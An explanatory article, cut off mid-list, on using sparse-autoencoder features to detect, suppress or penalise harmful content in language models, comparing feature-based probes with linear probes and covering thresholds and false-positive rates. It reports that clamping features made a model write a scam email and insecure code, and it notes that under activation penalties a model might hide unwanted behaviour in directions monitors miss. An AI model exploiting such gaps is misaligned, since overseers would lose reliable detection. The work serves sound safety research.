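# Using Learned Features to Moderate Language Models: Detection, Suppression and Activation Penalties

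## What are learned features, and how could they moderate a model?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token, it computes long lists of numbers that determine what it writes next. A second, much smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder, makes these lists easier to interpret by rewriting each one as a combination of a few learned features from a set of many thousands. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as mentions of a particular bridge, insecure program code or fraudulent emails. To moderate the model, an operator who has found a feature for fraudulent emails could monitor it for signs of fraud, turn it down while the model writes, or penalise the model during training whenever the feature is active.

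Operators commonly moderate language models from text alone. They run a separate classifier, usually also a language model, over the user's prompt or the finished reply, and block whatever it marks as harmful. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are guard models of this kind. Some newer systems check the reply as it is being written. Stream Qwen3Guard labels each token as it arrives, and another system cuts a reply off once it has flagged enough tokens. Mallagundla and Patel (2026) review these systems in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* before proposing a feature-based monitor. They point out that the streaming guards are still separate models, often with several billion parameters, and sort text into only two or three safety classes.

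A guard model works on the output of any language model, including one whose internals the operator cannot see, which is a large practical advantage. But its only input is text. The proposals for using features draw on the computation that produced the text.

### Activations, the residual stream and neurons

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. The vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token is an activation. Most work on features reads activations from the residual stream, a running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, layer ℓ updates the stream h like this:

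h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Attn is the attention step, which mainly brings in information from other tokens. MLP is a small network that transforms the information at the token's own position, and h′ is the stream after the attention step has added to it. Each layer only adds to the stream, so the stream at layer ℓ is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers up to that point have written. A monitor attached halfway up the stack therefore receives the accumulated output of the first half of the model.

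Some neurons (single units of the network, each of which outputs one number) stand for a single concept, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) reported that such neurons seem rare in large language models. This makes it hard to interpret an activation by reading one number at a time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates the problem with a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context. If some fraud also activated that neuron, an operator who blocked every reply on which it fired would block train timetables as well.

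Superposition is the usual explanation for why one neuron responds to several concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a direction in activation space, meaning a particular mixture of many neurons, and these directions overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives a small example in which two neurons represent three colours, with red as (1, 0), blue as (0, 1) and purple as (1, 1). The first neuron fires for both red and purple, so you can't tell from its value alone which colour is present.

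The overlap does little damage when concepts are sparse, meaning that only a few occur on any one token, because overlapping concepts then rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks trained on synthetic data. Barez and colleagues stress that it is still a hypothesis for full-size language models, and they cite work in which neurons came to respond to several concepts even though there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Some concepts also do not seem to lie along a single direction. Still, directions have turned out to be much easier to interpret than neurons, and a moderator can use them without knowing whether the theory is right.

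### The sparse autoencoder

Researchers search for those directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They freeze the language model, run a large body of text through it, record the activations at one chosen layer, and train the SAE to copy them. The SAE makes each copy from a middle stage that is far wider than the activation, but only a few of that stage's units may be active at once.

The encoder produces that middle stage. Given an activation h with d numbers, it computes

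f(h) = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

W_enc is a learned matrix with one row per feature, b_enc is a learned list of offsets, and σ is a simple function that sets low values to zero. The result has m entries, with m much larger than d, and entry i is the strength of feature i on that token. The decoder then builds the copy:

ĥ = W_dec f(h) + b_dec

Column i of W_dec is the direction that belongs to feature i. The decoder multiplies the direction of each active feature by that feature's strength and adds up the results. Training minimises

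L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ S(f(h))

The first term, the reconstruction loss, is the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, in which S measures how heavily the copy uses features and λ sets the penalty's weight. S can be the sum of the feature strengths (L1) or the number of active features (L0).

In the colour example, an SAE might have three features whose directions, each of length one, point towards red, blue and purple. It can copy the activation (1, 1) exactly either as red and blue, each at strength 1, or as purple alone at strength √2, about 1.41. The purple version has one active feature instead of two and a total strength of 1.41 instead of 2, so either form of the penalty is smaller for it. The penalty can therefore lead an SAE to learn a single feature for purple even though no neuron stands for purple.

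Early SAEs used the ReLU for σ, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Many recent ones use JumpReLU, which gives every feature its own learned threshold θ. A feature's entry in W_enc h + b_enc is called its pre-activation. If the threshold is 1.5, a pre-activation of 3.2 gives the feature a strength of 3.2, while a pre-activation of 1.2 gives it a strength of 0. A ReLU would keep the 1.2 as a weak false alarm. Lowering the feature's offset by 1.5 would remove the false alarm, but it would also cut the genuine signal from 3.2 to 1.7.

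*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) proposed JumpReLU SAEs to escape that trade-off. It compared designs on Gemma 2 9B, an open model, using SAEs of about 131,000 features at three depths. At equal sparsity, the JumpReLU copies were at least as faithful as those of the two leading alternatives. In the benchmark evidence that Barez and colleagues review, better copying does not reliably bring better results on practical tasks, so it is less certain how much this helps a moderator.

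Training rewards reconstructing the model's activations accurately from a small number of features. The loss has no term for concepts such as fraud or bridges, or for whether a person could understand a feature, so the recognisable features are a welcome by-product.

### How a feature gets its label

An SAE identifies its features only by number. To name a feature, researchers run a large collection of text through the model and gather the passages that activate the feature most strongly. A person or another language model then writes a short description of what the passages have in common, called the feature label. The label is a hypothesis based on a small sample of the text that activates the feature.

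*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), a paper from Anthropic, tested how well the labels of four features matched the text that activated them. For each feature, the company's language model Claude 3 Opus graded about 1,000 activations from 0 (the feature was unrelated to the passage) to 3 (it cleanly identified the highlighted text). Strong activations matched the labels very well, but weak ones matched less well. For example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge activated weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. The four features were not typical, because the researchers had picked them for being easy to interpret.

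In a broader comparison of 100 random features and 100 random neurons, Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation for each and then used it to predict activations on unseen text. By this measure, the features were significantly more interpretable on average. For 82% of a random sample of features, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so most features did not simply duplicate individual neurons.

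The grading exercise tested whether the concept is present when the feature fires. A moderator needs the feature to fire when the concept is present just as much. Templeton and colleagues call this sensitivity and found it harder to measure, partly because it is hard to produce an unbiased set of texts about a concept. As a basic check, they confirmed that the bridge feature fired on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. This is reassuring about the bridge feature but gives little support for relying on a feature to catch fraud, where each miss lets a harmful reply through.

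### The features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Much of the hope for moderating models with features comes from this 2024 study. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The SAEs' reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the features may miss up to 35% of it. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million in use.

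Even those 12 million features missed some concepts the model knew. The model could list all the London boroughs when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often it appeared in the training text, which makes it harder to use features to watch for rare and dangerous topics.

Among the features they did find, a good number concerned things that a moderator would care about:

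- deception and power-seeking, with features for secrecy, for manipulation and for biding one's time while hiding one's strength;
- bias, including racism, sexism and slurs;
- dangerous or criminal content, including the development of biological weapons and scam emails;
- insecure code and backdoors, and flattery of the user.

To test whether these features affected what the model wrote, the researchers used steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs. They steered by clamping, or fixing one feature's strength at a chosen value on every token. By default, the model refused to write an email asking someone to send the user money. With the scam-email feature clamped at ten times its observed maximum, it wrote one that asked for $1,000,000. With the insecure-code feature at five times its observed maximum, it wrote a C program that reserved one byte too few for a string,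 a classic security flaw.

One experiment came close to what a lie detector would have to do. The researchers asked the model to forget a word, which a transformer cannot do, and by default the model claimed it had. Just before that answer, a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. When they clamped this feature to twice its maximum activation, the model gave the word and explained that it could not forget it. The result is suggestive, but it comes from a single prompt, chosen because it reliably produced an untrue answer.

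Templeton and colleagues warned against making too much of such features. They wrote that knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying in the real world are all different. They added that their work showed only that many features might plausibly be useful for safety, not that any were useful in practice.

One of their own experiments illustrates this warning. They asked the model how to synthesise methamphetamine and looked for the features that contributed most to the word "cannot" in its refusal. The top contributor was a general harm feature, active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs and violence. A filter that flagged every text that activates this feature would flag refusals, which no moderator would want to block, and very likely news reports and history lessons too.

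### Reading, suppressing and penalising

Reading is the most direct of the three uses. A detector computes the strength of one or more features on each token and raises a flag when the result passes a threshold. Its recall is the share of harmful items it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. When harm is rare, even a low false-positive rate can make a detector unusable. If a service sends 100,000 replies a day, 100 of them harmful, a detector with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% catches 90 of the harmful replies but also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so about eleven of every twelve flags are false.

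The two alternatives to using features for moderation are guard models and linear probes. A linear probe is a classifier that also works on activations but needs no SAE. It multiplies each number in the raw activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. One row of the SAE's encoder does the same multiplication and addition. Researchers fit a probe's weights to labelled examples of one concept, such as a few thousand harmful and harmless replies, whereas an SAE learns its weights by training to reproduce activations, without concept labels.

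Templeton and colleagues saw two advantages of features over probes. An SAE is trained once and yields millions of directions, whereas each new probe may need its own dataset. An SAE can also reveal things nobody thought to look for, such as the feature for internal conflict in the forgetting experiment. When they built simple probes from the same few examples that had led them to particular features, the probes were uninterpretable and mostly useless for steering. They limited their conclusion because a probe normally needs more examples than that. In moderation, the operator usually knows the unwanted concept in advance and can collect examples of it. Barez and colleagues consider supervised methods such as linear probes the more direct tool in that case, while Mallagundla and Patel say it is contested whether features make the better classifier input.

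Any of these detectors may fail on data unlike its training data (out of distribution). The 2024 study gave some cause for optimism, because its SAEs' features fired on matching images even though the SAEs had been trained only on text. The feature for insecure code responded to both actual vulnerabilities and abstract discussion of them, which led Templeton and colleagues to hope that an SAE trained on general discussion of a danger would pick up specific instances. But a moderation system that relied on such a broad feature could also flag harmless text, such as a lecture on computer security.

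Suppressing a feature means clamping it to zero or a negative value while the model writes. The aim is to change the reply itself, whereas a detector can only stop it. A guard model can block a reply or trigger a new attempt, but it cannot change the computation that produces the reply. Moderation requires turning features down, but most of the steering experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet turned them up. In one of the few exceptions, researchers clamped a feature for code errors to a large negative value, and the model predicted the output of a faulty program as though the fault were absent. One question they left for later work was whether suppression could give high assurance that a model will not help with chemical or biological weapons.

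Activation penalties intervene during training. Developers add a penalty to the model's training loss, or subtract one from its reward, whenever a chosen feature fires, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the penalty. If this works, the finished model needs no monitor or clamp for that behaviour. A guard model could supply a penalty too, but only for what the model writes, whereas an activation penalty can in principle apply to a deceptive plan that never appears in the text. The risk is that the model, instead of stopping the unwanted behaviour, may keep it and represent it along directions that the feature does not pick up.

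All three uses require access to the model's activations and an SAE trained for that model and the chosen layer. People outside the companies that own the models are therefore mostly limited to open models. Ready-made SAEs exist for several open models, including Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

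## How is a detector built from features?

A feature-based detector is a small classifier added to a language model and an SAE, both of which stay fixed while the classifier is trained. To build one, developers need texts labeled harmful or harmless. They pick a layer, run the texts through the model and the SAE, condense each text's feature strengths into one list of numbers, and fit a classifier to those lists. The result is usually called an SAE probe. Finally, they set the probe's threshold.

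Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, followed this recipe to build probes for two open models, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took 900 harmful and 900 benign prompts from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, and used 1,200 for training, 300 for choosing settings (the validation set) and 300 for testing. They grouped exact and near duplicates before splitting the prompts, because having almost the same prompt in both the training and test sets could inflate a probe's test score.

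### Choosing a layer and an autoencoder

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, compared early, middle and late layers of three Gemma 2 models on tasks such as screening prompts for harm and detecting toxic language. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct. Middle layers usually scored slightly higher, perhaps because they balance information about wording with information about meaning. Because the advantage is small, it makes sense to try several layers and keep the one that does best on the validation set. Mei and Ma did this with three candidate layers per model and chose layer 17 of Gemma, halfway up the stack, and layer 24 of Llama, three-quarters of the way up.

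Ready-made SAEs for the same layer differ in how many features they have and how many are active on a typical token. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested how both numbers affect SAE probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks with Gemma 2 9B. The total number of features made little difference. Probes did better with SAEs that keep more features active per token, even though the sparsity penalty in SAE training pushes that number down. A plausible reason is that a less sparse SAE preserves more of the activation, including details a classifier can use.

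### From tokens to a whole text

The SAE produces a separate list of feature strengths for every token. A 200-token prompt run through an SAE with 65,536 features produces about 13 million numbers, nearly all of them zero. The classifier needs one list of fixed length per text, so developers have to pool the per-token lists into one.

The simplest method is to keep only the last token's strengths. This is less wasteful than it sounds, because attention lets the last token draw on everything before it. The main alternative is max pooling, which keeps the highest strength that each feature reaches anywhere in the text:

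F_i = max over t of f_i(t)

Here f_i(t) is the strength of feature i on token t. Suppose a fraud feature has strengths of 0, 0, 4.1, 0 and 0.3 on the five tokens of a short message. The last-token method gives 0.3, max pooling gives 4.1 and averaging gives 0.88. If the same five tokens appear in the middle of a harmless document of 1,000 tokens, the average falls to 0.0044, but the maximum is still 4.1.

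*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports this dilution in probes on raw activations at Google DeepMind. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. Replacing the average with a maximum helped, because the surrounding text no longer diluted the signal from a short harmful passage.

Taking the maximum also has a weakness, because every additional harmless token is another chance for a feature to fire by mistake, and one mistake is enough to change the result for the whole text. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) addressed this by averaging their probe's scores over a sliding window of neighbouring tokens during training. One design that Kramár and colleagues tested takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and then keeps the highest average.

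Gallifant and colleagues instead added up each feature's strength over all tokens, then replaced the total with 1 if it exceeded 1 and with 0 otherwise. The classifier then receives only a record of which features appeared in the text. All of these methods except the last-token one discard word order. With max pooling, a text that mentions a poison in its first paragraph and a kitchen in its last can produce much the same list of feature strengths as a text that mentions them together, unless some feature responds to the combination.

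### Fitting the classifier

The standard choice is logistic regression, which forms a weighted sum of the pooled strengths, as a linear probe does with raw activations, and converts it into a probability:

z = w · F + b, p(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A feature with a positive weight raises the probability that the text is harmful, and one with a negative weight lowers it.

Mei and Ma had 1,200 training prompts and up to 65,536 features. With so many more weights than examples, a classifier can fit its training data perfectly by exploiting coincidences, such as a feature for cooking that happened to fire on three harmful prompts and no benign ones. An L1 penalty limits this by adding to the loss a cost proportional to the absolute size of every weight. They used a penalty that is mostly L1:

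L = (1/N) Σ log(1 + e^(−y_i z_i)) + λ (0.9 Σ|w_j| + 0.05 Σ w_j²)

The first part is small when the probe gives harmful prompts (y = +1) high scores and benign prompts (y = −1) low ones. The second part is the penalty, and λ sets its strength.

The L1 term adds the same penalty for each unit of weight, however small the weight already is. A feature gets a weight of exactly zero if using it would improve the fit by less than the added penalty. The squared term, known as an L2 penalty, adds almost nothing for very small weights, so on its own it would leave nearly every feature with a little influence. Because the penalties depend on the size of the weight, Mei and Ma first divided each feature's strength by its typical size in the training data. Otherwise a feature with naturally low strengths would need a large weight and be penalized more.

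The finished probes used 415 of the 65,536 features for Gemma and 862 of the 32,768 for Llama. The main practical reason for preferring L1 here is that a person can read through 415 feature labels, though that is still a long list to keep in mind when explaining why the probe flagged a particular prompt.

### One feature, a few features or a tree

Developers can also use far fewer features. Most comparisons between the options use the ROC AUC (AUC), the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

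A single feature is the easiest detector to explain, since it needs only a threshold. Kantamneni and colleagues found one that identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.64 when they translated the sentences into French, because the feature did not fire on the French phrase. The best single feature for a task may also have no sensible connection with it. The best feature for recognising headlines from Barack Obama's presidency fired on strings of numbers and reached an AUC of 0.78.

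To choose a small set of features, Kantamneni and colleagues calculated each feature's average strength on the positive and on the negative training examples. They kept the k features with the largest difference between the two averages and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on them. Performance rose with k, so they used 128 features for accuracy and 16 when they wanted a probe that was easy to interpret.

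It is less clear whether keeping every feature helps. Gallifant and colleagues tested toxicity detection across languages and got F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90 with the full set and 0.75 to 0.80 with small selections. But averaged over all layers and language pairs, the small selections had a higher mean score and varied less. So the full set scored best in favourable configurations, but a small set was safer when the configuration was uncertain.

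A decision tree turns a few features into a series of yes-or-no questions. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained trees to recognise prompts about biological weapons. A simplified two-level tree used three features, which represented dangerous pathogens, turning something into an aerosol, and keeping a pathogen viable. The thresholds were all close to zero, so each question was effectively whether a feature had fired. The decisions of such a small tree are easy to follow, but even trees five levels deep performed worse than logistic regression on the same task.

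### Anthropic's classifier for bioweapons prompts

The trees were a side result of an experiment, which Anthropic published in October 2024, on whether features make better classifier inputs than raw activations. Bricken and colleagues asked readers to treat the work like preliminary results at a lab meeting "rather than a mature paper".

The researchers used a small 18-layer transformer and Claude 3 Sonnet, for which they used an SAE with 1 million features. They read the residual stream at the middle layer of each model. They trained the classifiers on synthetic data to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biology, then tested them on other synthetic datasets and one set of human-written prompts. The feature classifiers had an L1 penalty and the raw-activation classifiers had an L2 penalty, and the researchers chose the strength of each on a validation set.

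Max pooling was one of three choices that made a large difference. The feature classifiers outperformed the raw-activation classifiers on every synthetic dataset when they used max pooling, but not when they used only the last token.

The SAE's own training text also mattered. SAEs trained on a mix with extra biology text gave better classifiers on every dataset except the human-written one. This fits Templeton and colleagues' earlier finding that an SAE tends to miss concepts that are rare in its training text. It also means an operator may need a special SAE for biology and perhaps another for fraud, which reduces the saving from training one SAE for many purposes.

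The last choice was how to format the data. Chat models learn from text with tags that mark the human and assistant turns. If the language model's training data had these tags, the data for the SAE and the classifier needed them too.

The most favourable result for features came from out-of-distribution data. The researchers translated one of the synthetic test sets into several languages, including Korean and Hebrew, and into encodings such as base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters and digits. On this set, the feature classifier ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 96% of the time (an AUC of 0.96), compared with 90% for the raw-activation classifier (0.90). The gap was smaller on the untranslated version. In one example, a student asked about the long-term effects of pneumonia. The raw-activation classifier classified the question differently in standard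 English and in text-message spelling, while the feature classifier correctly labelled both versions harmless.

On the human-written prompts, however, the last-token method beat max pooling, and with Claude 3 Sonnet the raw activations did slightly better than the features. Bricken and colleagues were not sure why, but they suggested that max pooling, which gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt, had let it overfit to quirks of the synthetic data. The human-written prompts are the more relevant test for a moderator, because real users write their own prompts.

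A stronger baseline for raw activations might also have narrowed the gap on the synthetic data. Max pooling took the highest value of each entry of the activation vector separately. Single entries rarely represent anything on their own, so their maxima may not be informative, and Kantamneni and colleagues later found that this kind of pooling works poorly.

The researchers also trained a classifier on what the SAE leaves out, which is the original activation minus the SAE's copy of it. This classifier performed about as well as the ones trained on features or raw activations. They suggested a reason but did not investigate it: the sparsity penalty makes features weaker than they should be, so a trace of each may survive in the remainder. In cases where the features had done worse than raw activations, adding the remainder's prediction to the features closed the gap. However, this adds an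 input that has no human-readable label.

Bricken and colleagues concluded that using features adds considerable complexity, and that raw activations may be better when performance matters more than the benefits of features.

### How the labels exposed a false cue

One benefit is that a person can inspect what the classifier has learned. Bricken and colleagues looked up the features with the largest weights and read the training examples on which they fired. One feature with a large negative weight, which made the classifier more likely to judge a prompt harmless, fired on instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italics, even though formatting has no bearing on whether a question about biology is dangerous.

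In three of the synthetic datasets, the feature fired on 10–15% of the prompts, and most of its activity was on harmless ones. The process that generated the prompts had tended to put formatting requests in the harmless half, and the classifier had learned this pattern. The classifier could therefore misjudge a harmful prompt that contained a formatting request.

When the researchers removed the feature and retrained the classifier, its performance fell on most of the synthetic datasets but did not change on the human-written prompts. The cue had therefore been raising scores on test sets that shared the training set's flaw. The translated test set was one of the three datasets with the cue, so the cue may account for part of the 0.96.

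The raw-activation classifier had also picked up this cue, but it would have been hard to find by looking at the classifier's weights. Bricken and colleagues considered features particularly well suited to finding such flaws. Kantamneni and colleagues used a feature to find a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written texts. The feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops, because the AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They could also find this flaw without an SAE, by running an ordinary logistic-regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and seeing that it responded most strongly to punctuation. Features make the check more convenient, partly because tools for labelling them already exist, and they can separate several cues that a single probe would mix together.

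### Setting the threshold

The AUC summarises performance over all possible thresholds, but a working detector uses only one. To set it, developers usually choose an acceptable false-positive rate and score a large collection of harmless texts. For a rate of 1% and 10,000 harmless texts, the threshold is the 100th highest score.

Mei and Ma allowed at most 5% false positives on their roughly 150 benign validation prompts, which meant seven false alarms. This set is far too small to test a much stricter limit, such as 0.01%. At that rate, a developer would expect one false alarm in 10,000 harmless texts and would need perhaps 100,000 texts to measure the rate with any confidence.

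Strict limits on the false-positive rate matter because false alarms can far outnumber correct flags when harm is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 prompts are harmful. A detector with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% raises 95 correct flags and 9,999 false ones. A stricter threshold might lower the recall to 80% and the false-positive rate to 0.01%. The detector would then raise 80 correct flags and about 100 false ones, so 44% of its flags would be correct. It would miss 15 more harmful prompts but raise roughly 9,900 fewer false alarms.

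In general, if π is the share of prompts that are harmful, R the recall and F the false-positive rate,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

For half of the flags to be correct, F has to be about as small as πR. In the example, with a recall of 80%, that means one false alarm per 12,500 harmless prompts. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about systems that watch computer networks for break-ins, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is their limiting factor.

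A detector with a good AUC can still raise far more false alerts than true ones when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested a detector that looks for signs of an attack in the record of an AI agent's actions. Its AUC was 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of sessions, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The detector did not use SAE features, but the same arithmetic applies to detectors that do.

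Operators can use a loose threshold if a flag only triggers a closer look. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system in which a first classifier that needs little computation passes about 10% of traffic to a more accurate one. They set the second classifier's threshold so that, on its own, it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A later version that included linear probes flagged 0.05% of real traffic. An SAE probe could replace the first classifier, where a false alarm leads to some extra computation rather than a refusal.

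The false-positive rate also depends on which harmless texts the developer measures it on. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced the predecessor of this system, reports false-positive rates of 1.50% on the chemistry questions in MMLU, a standard exam benchmark, and 26.05% on those in GPQA, a harder one. A threshold that works well for general conversation could block about a quarter of the questions from a chemistry department.

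Even small changes in how a prompt is presented can change a detector's decision. Mei and Ma rewrote their test prompts without changing the request, for instance by adding an unrelated sentence or the word "Prompt:" at the start. The AUC of their probes stayed above 0.90 throughout, but 4.2–9.5% of the decisions changed.

Thresholds can also go out of date. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set the thresholds of linear probes for a 1% false-positive rate and then updated the underlying language model. In the worst case, the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, or about 151,000 false alarms in the example of a million prompts. The AUC hardly moved, because an update that raises all scores by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. Scoring a stored set of harmless prompts on the new model and resetting the threshold restored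 the target rate without new labels. The operator of an SAE probe would have at least as much reason to repeat this check after every update, because both the SAE and the classifier learned from the old model's activations.

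## Do feature-based detectors beat simpler probes?

In most direct comparisons, a linear probe on raw activations detects a known concept at least as well as an SAE probe, and it needs no SAE. One of the more favourable results for features is Anthropic's bioweapons classifier, where they did better than simpler probes on some test sets and worse on others.

Researchers had expected SAE probes to do slightly worse than simpler probes on data like their training data, because SAEs reproduce activations imperfectly, but hoped they would do better on unfamiliar data. A linear probe can use any direction in activation space, including one that tracks an accidental pattern in the training set, such as punctuation. A probe limited to a few SAE features can use only the concepts those features represent. If one of those concepts were harmful intent, the probe should keep working when the wording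 changes.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this idea in *Negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research* (2025). They used probes on the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to detect prompts with harmful intent. A prompt counted as harmful if the user asked for something harmful, whether or not the model refused.

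The training data combined harmful prompts from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Some of the harmful prompts had jailbreaks added, which are texts meant to stop a model from refusing. The data also included harmless requests about harmful-looking texts, such as asking only how many words a text contained, so a probe that reacted to dangerous words alone would make mistakes.

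The out-of-distribution set came from other sources, including a collection of harmless prompts that models often refuse because they look toxic. It also used two jailbreaks and two harmless rewrites that never appeared in training. One rewrite asked the model to repeat the text in capitals, and the other asked for synonyms of its key words. Where the researchers had jailbreaks of different strengths, they put the weaker ones in the training set to make the test harder. They had 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the out-of-distribution test.

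The researchers read the residual stream at layer 20, which gave the most reliable results. The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 out of distribution. The best single feature could not fit the training set. Using five or more features closed most of the gap, and about 20 were enough to fit the training set and do well on new prompts of the same kind. But these small sets of features did distinctly worse on out-of-distribution prompts, while the linear probe did almost as well as before, which was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

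The SAEs may have done worse than the linear probe because they had learned from the wrong text. The ready-made SAEs for the chat model had been trained on general text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's own replies. Smith and colleagues fine-tuned them on real chats, which closed about half the gap to the probe. They also tried training SAEs from scratch on chats, resetting some of the features before fine-tuning, and adding the probe's own prompts to the fine-tuning data. None of these variants did clearly better than the others.

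The comparison slightly favoured the linear probe because the learned features had helped clean its training data. While inspecting the features that best separated the two training sets, the researchers found one for question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this and similar formatting differences before the final comparison. Otherwise, the linear probe might have relied on them as shortcuts and generalised less well.

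Linear probes can also raise many false alarms. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that linear probes for harmful requests flagged 29–42% of the harmless but harmful-sounding prompts in an independent dataset. A threshold chosen on one dataset did not carry over to another.

### What the reconstruction loses

A probe on 20 features might fail because 20 are too few, or because the SAE has already lost the relevant information. To look for lost information, Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on ĥ, the SAE's copy of the activation. Using d_i for the direction of feature i, the probe's score is

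w · ĥ = Σ f_i (w · d_i) + constant

This probe can draw on every active feature, so the number of features is no longer a limit. For any given w, the score on the original activation differs only by what the SAE left out:

w · h = w · ĥ + w · (h − ĥ)

If the last term helps separate harmful from harmless prompts, a probe on the copy can't use it. The table shows how much worse the probes on the copies did than the probe on the raw activations.

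| SAE | Training data | Test data of the same kind | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss is negligible on familiar data but much larger on unfamiliar data. If these differences are in AUC, as the team's main scores are, the ready-made SAE lowers the out-of-distribution result from 0.999 to about 0.95. The probe would then rank a harmful prompt below a harmless one in about one of every 20 pairs, compared with one in 1,000 when it uses raw activations.

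So the SAE keeps almost everything needed to tell the training sets apart, but it seems to lose something that helps with new kinds of prompts. This is plausible because SAEs are trained to minimize squared reconstruction error, so dropping a direction that contributes little to the activation barely raises the loss, even if that direction matters for safety. It also fits Anthropic's finding that a classifier trained only on what the SAE left out worked about as well as one trained on features.

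Fine-tuning on chats recovered only about a fifth of the out-of-distribution loss in this test, but it closed about half the gap for the sparse probes. It may have helped mainly by gathering the relevant information into fewer features.

### Why a few features did not generalise better

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations and suspect that more than one is true. The SAE may represent the relevant concepts imprecisely or lack some of them, and better SAEs could fix both problems. But the model may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case a sparse probe would not detect it well even with a perfect SAE.

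They also came to doubt their original argument. A misleading cue can have its own feature, just as a genuine one can, so limiting the number of features a probe uses does not by itself favour the genuine cue. It could even favour the misleading one, since a single feature is enough to detect a question mark, while detecting harmful intent may take many.

### A comparison on 113 tasks

A single task could be a poor match for SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues tested 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had been on a newspaper's front page and whether one sentence follows logically from another. They also repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

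The researchers asked whether adding SAE probes to a toolkit of standard methods would help a practitioner. The toolkit had five methods that work on raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on compressed activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation AUC and recorded its AUC on the test set. They then added the SAE probes and repeated the selection.

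Suppose the best standard method scores 0.91 on the validation set and 0.90 on the test set, while an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.88. A practitioner would choose the SAE probe for its higher validation score, and would get a test score 0.02 lower than the standard method's. Comparing many SAE probes on the test set could easily turn up one that seems to win, but a practitioner has to choose using validation scores.

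With plenty of balanced data, the selection picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. This was no surprise, because features should help most when a good linear probe is hard to learn. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore created four harder conditions:

- **Scarce data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Class imbalance:** positive examples made up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the data.
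- **Label noise:** the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels.
- **Covariate shift:** the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance because they were in another language or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters.

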